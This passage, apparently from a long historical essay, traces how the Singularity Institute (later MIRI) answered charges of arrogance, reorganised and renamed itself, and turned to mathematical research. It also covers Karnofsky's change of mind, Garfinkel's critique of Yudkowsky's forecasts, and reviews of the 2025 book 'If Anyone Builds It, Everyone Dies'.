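Muehlhauser was not satisfied. He said he had no management experience and had solved almost every problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. Many of the reforms came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. In many cases the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality", not money. He also said that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

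This came close to accepting Karnofsky's charge. One reader went further and asked whether people who had ignored the basic books on running a charity might also be ignoring basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. The worry was reasonable, though bad bookkeeping is weak evidence about how well someone understands AI.

The neglect may have had causes other than arrogance. A commenter who had watched several other nonprofits, including Wikimedia's British chapter, said they often took years to discover things that seemed obvious afterwards. Someone who remembered the institute's earlier years said the staff had been too exhausted by other problems to notice this one. Yudkowsky had read the beginner's guide in 2000, when he was founding the institute.

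Yudkowsky then clarified that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He knew he could not run the organisation himself, and the people he hoped would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences had not succeeded either. The funding had kept the institute going until it could take a chance on Muehlhauser. After a later conversation, Muehlhauser said he thought more highly of Yudkowsky's general rationality, because several apparent blunders now seemed harder to foresee or not to be mistakes at all.

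When a reader asked Muehlhauser whether he was allowed to say such things in public, he replied that the board had not even questioned him about it. Another commenter knew of only one established organisation that would have put an untrained intern in charge, as the institute had. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not manage the institute and let a newcomer do it, which suggests that he was not arrogant about everything.

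In July 2012, Muehlhauser answered Karnofsky point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought its staff were more rational than most people but had "often overestimated their own rationality, myself included". This went further than his concession in January that the institute *seemed* too arrogant. He also acknowledged that the institute had acquired "some bad reputation" that a new organisation would not have.

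But he rejected Karnofsky's test. He argued that rationality only weakly predicts success, that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable route to it, and that inventing commercial products would mostly distract the institute from its work. Karnofsky responded that rationality strongly predicts success among people with similar advantages. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit, but did not think they justified supporting the institute. He did not announce a change of mind until 2016.

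### A narrower institute with a new name

The institute also gave up much of what it had been doing. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, written in July 2012, Muehlhauser said the institute had been in "pretty bad shape" when he arrived. He thought its most impressive achievement of the past year was probably launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that trains people to reason better. *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) still listed spinning off CFAR among the institute's plans, but by December the institute described CFAR as separate.

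The staff planned the spin-off because, according to the December 2011 progress report, working on both AI risk and rationality education confused people about what the institute was. They also hoped the new organisation would bring in money for work on existential risk. In his July reply, Muehlhauser mentioned another motive from internal discussions: "We need to improve our own rationality". The spin-off left the institute with less reason to advertise how well its staff could think, but the staff had planned it before either Karnofsky's critique or the arrogance post.

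On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012), which teaches business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies, announced that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org address. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI. Muehlhauser wrote there that after 12 years of largely building a movement, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

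The sale also required the institute to change its name, to prevent confusion between the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers it consulted had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2013), the LessWrong user who shared the news welcomed a name that would not give newcomers "weird initial associations". The new website featured MIRI's research and research advisors prominently on the home page, according to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013).

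In April, MIRI (2013) explained why it would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI and put less effort into public outreach. MIRI was not sure that more outreach would achieve much, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge were doing it with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". Good research on strategy was hard to buy, because few people knew enough to do it. It was also hard to interest academics in this research, which was speculative and rested on assumptions that many of them did not share. A mathematician, by contrast, could work on a clearly stated problem without believing that AI was dangerous.

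MIRI had some evidence for this. At its first mathematics workshop, in November 2012, four people spent a week on a problem and produced a system of logic that uses probabilities to get partly around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians commented on it within hours. The institute's claims about its own ability had not attracted that kind of attention. A year earlier, the friend quoted in the arrogance post had warned that mathematicians would distrust Yudkowsky because he had so few technical publications.

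One reader's first suggestion in the January thread was more formal results, but the institute had wanted to move in this direction long before that. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that it had been the goal "for roughly a decade". In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant from MIRI gave reasons for this that were unrelated to reputation. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, and that some insights into strategy would come only from working on Friendly AI directly.

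### The promised papers

In July 2012 Muehlhauser reported that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all previous years combined. He had described the earlier total as "very few", so it was easy to exceed. In December he said the institute had produced more than 30 research papers since its founding.

MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gives firmer numbers for its work on strategy and exposition, leaving the mathematical papers for a later post. MIRI published four papers itself and sent four to journals, which had accepted two and were still considering the others. Four chapters written in 2011 and 2012 also appeared in a peer-reviewed book. These dozen pieces were real progress, but far fewer than the 30 to 40 unwritten papers, most of them on strategy, that Muehlhauser had mentioned in December 2011. Two years later he still described an "uncommonly large backlog"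 of strategic research that nobody had clearly explained.

Timeless decision theory had a similar history. Yudkowsky's account had existed as a working paper since November 2010. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) published a more succinct treatment, written by Alex Altair, a former research fellow, rather than Briggs.

Formal publication did not guarantee that the work was right. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the institute published a study of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, drawn from a database the institute's researchers had assembled. They found that experts seemed no better than anyone else at making these predictions. In 2017 MIRI added a warning that the findings were based on an error in the data.

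Most people did not find the institute's work through journals. MIRI said in its 2013 strategy that its explanatory papers were useful mainly because thousands of people read them on its website and because staff sent them to interested contacts. This partly supports Muehlhauser's old doubts about journals, although it is little evidence about the scholars who had never taken the institute seriously enough to visit the website.

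### Public tone

The institute's management and output clearly changed, but the evidence about its tone is mixed. Muehlhauser became more guarded. In January 2012 he listed his own powers, but in the 2013 review he wrote that experienced professors "are not yet knocking down our door" and admitted that he had no good measure of how useful the year's research had been to others.

Some of the old habits survived. The participants in the first mathematics workshop estimated that their result was worth one to three papers "if published", and the institute repeated this estimate to donors in its December 2012 newsletter, before there was a paper to read. Singularity University's press release described the institute as "one of the world's leading research institutes" on the social consequences of advanced AI, although by Muehlhauser's account that July, only two organisations were working most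 directly on the danger.

There is less evidence about whether Yudkowsky, the subject of most of the complaints, changed. The Scientific American journalist saw the "arrogance of the autodidact" in his writings and said so after the institute had changed its name. But the remark was about his writings in general, so it doesn't show whether Yudkowsky had begun to write differently.

In the February 2014 note on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, multifoliaterose, one of the institute's severest critics, wrote that it had "evolved substantially" and that the criticisms of 2010 no longer applied to it. In the same note, multifoliaterose called the original picture of the institute unrepresentative, and so was correcting an earlier mistake as well as judging the reforms.

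## The later record on arrogance and credibility

Multifoliaterose had warned in 2010 that Yudkowsky's most incredible claims would discredit both him and the warning about AI. But people who find Yudkowsky arrogant might refuse to give the institute money, stop trusting his judgement, or decide that AI is not dangerous after all, and any of these can happen without the others.

### Belief in the argument and money for the institute

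Holden Karnofsky turned the institute down in 2012 but later accepted much of its argument. By 2016 he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had started inside GiveWell. That September, he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that he had gone from a sceptic of work on AI risk to an advocate. He explained why at length in a companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

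Karnofsky first heard the argument in 2007. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that nobody should assume it would be friendly, but he felt unqualified to judge whether the institute's ideas mattered. So he looked at who endorsed them, and found almost nobody with relevant expertise. He guessed that the experts had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to give them. By 2012 he thought the main one was that people could build AI as a "tool", which works out answers and shows them to its users, instead of an "agent" that acts by itself.

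What he saw as the institute's overconfidence made him doubt its argument more, though it mattered less to him than the experts' silence. He repeated his 2012 complaint that its staff had "unrealistic pictures of their abilities" and resisted testing their views. He also added a reason he had left out then, that the staff had seemed to think they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

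Bad manners did not put Karnofsky off. He found the community's way of talking "very natural and intuitively appealing", including its preference for intense debate over politeness. If anything, this made him warier, because he suspected that he and they were both too easily impressed by arguments made in a particular style.

He began to change his mind after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them "for fear of appearing unserious to others", but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

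The biggest surprise for Karnofsky was the reception of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the same danger. He had skimmed it before it came out and thought its message very similar to the institute's, though "more clearly and carefully stated". He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the critics' objections compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument.

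In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. The reports Karnofsky heard from the conference convinced him that the experts had no strong hidden objections to Bostrom's arguments, though he did not read the open letter that followed as a clear endorsement of them. He concluded that no academic field really covered the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

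The success of *Superintelligence* is the closest we have to a test of whether the messenger mattered, since Bostrom made much the same case as Yudkowsky and people listened. But Bostrom also wrote more carefully, had a post at Oxford, and published as excitement about machine learning was growing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Yudkowsky's manner. Karnofsky gathered from friends in the field that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. People who had never heard the argument could not have rejected it because Yudkowsky seemed arrogant. Some may have avoided his writings because of his reputation, but Karnofsky does not say so, and the subject itself may have put them off, since talk of superintelligent machines can sound unserious from anyone.

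Karnofsky took about eight years to decide that the risk was real. He considered whether he had been avoiding "low-status people and/or arguments", and said it did not feel that way, though he knew of no good way to check. MIRI's better management improved his opinion of the organization, but he listed this among the lesser reasons for his change of mind.

After accepting the argument, he did not immediately fund the people who had first made it to him. The first AI grant-making he describes, in 2015, supported a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute. His account is good evidence about one important funder, but it provides little evidence of how much money the Singularity Institute lost from everyone else.

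### The status explanation at greater length

In January 2012 Yudkowsky suggested that people call him arrogant because he attempts things above his social rank, but he could not say what triggered their reaction. His *Hero Licensing* (2017) gave a fuller theory. He wrote most of the piece in 2014, as an imaginary conversation set in 2010, and published it as a supplement to *Inadequate Equilibria*, his book on when people can reasonably think they know better than the experts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, called the book "wise, funny, and best of all useful".

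In the dialogue, a younger Yudkowsky has just started his Harry Potter novel and gives himself a 10% chance of the success it later had. It became the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website. A critic called Pat Modesto thinks 0.1% would be generous and asks what he has written that could justify such confidence. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks Pat wants proof that he already has enough status to try.

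According to the theory, most people feel you need a certain amount of status before reaching for more. Even saying you have a real chance of success counts as reaching, so others feel they have to slap you down. They then need a reason you will fail, and a convenient one is that more important people must already have the matter under control.

A second critic, Maude, shows how this works for AI. She first says plenty of researchers are already working on the problem. When Yudkowsky answers that, she says research funders must have looked into it and found it unimportant, and later that they must be planning to deal with it when the time is right.

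Pat and Maude also disagree with each other. Pat knows fan fiction and thinks that writing its most popular story would be harder than making an important contribution to AI safety. Maude cares more about AI and finds this ridiculous. Yudkowsky's theory is that what people find presumptuous depends on which hierarchy they know. This improves on his 2012 comments because researchers could test it. But Pat and Maude are fictional, and Yudkowsky wrote their lines after the novel had succeeded.

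Karnofsky had once assumed, much as Maude does, that the experts had good reasons they were not sharing. He was wrong, as the theory would predict. But unlike Maude, who always finds another excuse, he had drawn an ordinary inference from their silence and gave it up when the evidence went against it.

The most damaging objection in the comments is that Pat's question is fair when somebody is asking for money. One commenter wrote that people who want other people's resources, or who might harm them, should expect questions about whether they know what they are doing. The institute depended on donors, so it owed an answer that a novelist writing in his spare time would not. Another commenter said that Pat was predicting Yudkowsky's future performance from his past performance, which doesn't depend on rank.

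One commenter usually took questions like Pat's as a challenge to a person's status. Another asked how to tell such a challenge from ordinary disbelief. For example, if Alice says the Earth is flat, Bob can ask for evidence without caring how important she is. A third reader complained that status could explain almost anything, since people can also gain status by challenging experts.

The novel shows that Yudkowsky's public persona could attract people as well as repel them. He reported that it had brought at least one International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist to MIRI's workshops. One commenter thought his biggest accomplishment was arguably building a subculture that considered his work worth donating to.

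### Trust in Yudkowsky's judgement

By 2022, some people who took AI risk very seriously argued that Yudkowsky was a poor guide to its size. That April he had published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction as almost certain. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many readers were giving Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that they should trust Yudkowsky no more than any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

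Garfinkel bases his case on Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass human intelligence, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers using some deep insights to write an AI that could improve itself, with little computing power and little warning to the rest of the world. Hanson expected computing power and data to matter more, and Garfinkel thought the following decade supported Hanson's view more than Yudkowsky's.

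Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated his early arguments about AI as nearly decisive when they still had large gaps. These examples bear on whether Yudkowsky really was overconfident, which Muehlhauser had left open in 2012. By 2012, the nanotechnology deadline had passed, and so had the date Yudkowsky had given as his best guess for when his team would succeed.

But Garfinkel said he had picked the examples because they looked bad. He expected a full review to be more favorable, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something. Yudkowsky had also disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel thought, though, that Yudkowsky had done this mainly because the early writing underrated the difficulty of making AI safe, and that he had not faced up to his habit of making dramatic forecasts.

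Although Garfinkel distrusted Yudkowsky's numbers, he still took the danger seriously. He estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, which he called "extremely high", and thought AI risk might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival.

He did worry that very high estimates without strong justification could make the community look "irrational, cultish, or potentially even threatening" to outsiders, and lead some people to dismiss its concerns. He thought people who make strange claims get a better hearing if they express real uncertainty. He offered no evidence for this, and his own experience suggests that certainty can also be persuasive. He said that "Death with Dignity" contained no substantial new arguments but had a large effect on readers who already respected its author.

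Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote the main reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought most people without such embarrassing records had never made big claims, largely because they had not had the early insights. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo thought that Yudkowsky was most useful as a guide to which ideas deserved attention and that his exact probabilities mattered much less.

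Another commenter disagreed, because people who decide how to divide up money need to know the probabilities. Preventing extinction from a pandemic would matter in only one future in 10,000 if AI were 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but would keep more than half its value if that figure were below 50%. A third commenter thought Yudkowsky had been about the best person in the world to listen to on AI between 2004 and 2014, but advised readers to accept his view that "we're probably doomed" without the 99% figure.

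After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that his central thesis was "importantly under-supported". He acknowledged that he had listed Yudkowsky's failures without properly weighing them against Yudkowsky's originality and long experience. He also said he should have explained how he chose the examples and might drop one of them. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. When one critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, Garfinkel replied that few young people start an organisation and devote years of their lives to such a forecast.

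The concession was reasonable. A selection of failures can show that somebody is sometimes badly overconfident, but not how he compares with other forecasters.

### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published a book with an unhedged title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if AI companies succeed in building machines smarter than people, everyone on Earth will die.

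Some reviewers disliked how *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was written. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, Stephen Marche compared it in the New York Times to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being stuck in a room with irritating students on mushrooms. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book ought to be a "wakeup call" about AI, but regretted that it was "such a chore to read".

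Other reviewers had more trouble with the reasoning. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book "marginally less condescending" than its authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with confusing examples and underexplained premises. Kraus (2025) stated his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

That November, the founders of the AI company Mechanize made the bluntest attack on the evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that a book with such a title should be full of evidence that everyone will die, and that this one was not. Critics had accused the three of doing work that would destroy the world, which gave them an obvious interest in the answer but does not make their objection wrong.

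They also said they had chosen this book because the AI safety community had no standard argument to answer, and the book, by its central figure, Yudkowsky, was the closest thing to an official case. His reputation can therefore affect belief in the argument, since readers who think he has failed to prove his case may conclude that nobody else has a better one. This risk comes from his prominence and would exist even if he were modest.

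*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that arguments for a high risk of extinction have little empirical support and that nobody can falsify them. It added, "This does not mean they're wrong". Its author was optimistic that developers would learn to make AI safe by improving it step by step, but still considered safety research important.

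The book also had many admirers. The New Yorker put it on its list of the year's best books so far, and the physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus compared Tegmark's praise with the New York Times's scorn and thought the truth lay somewhere in between.

The Guardian's favourable *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) brought up the same failed nanotechnology forecast that Garfinkel had used, but said that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* likewise held that the only question that matters is whether the book's claim is correct.

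Yudkowsky and Soares display praise on the book's website from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Bart Selman, a professor of computer science at Cornell. They also quote Aaronson, who says only that he wants people to debate the book's ideas and keep its thesis in mind. Authors choose their own blurbs, so these do not show what experts in general think. But Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, and that complaint would be hard to make about Yudkowsky now.

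By this time people no longer needed to trust Yudkowsky to take the danger seriously, because many respected AI researchers and other public figures had signed a 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment with Yudkowsky's book. Because of that statement, the reviewer had looked forward to the book and hoped that it would clearly explain why the experts were so worried.
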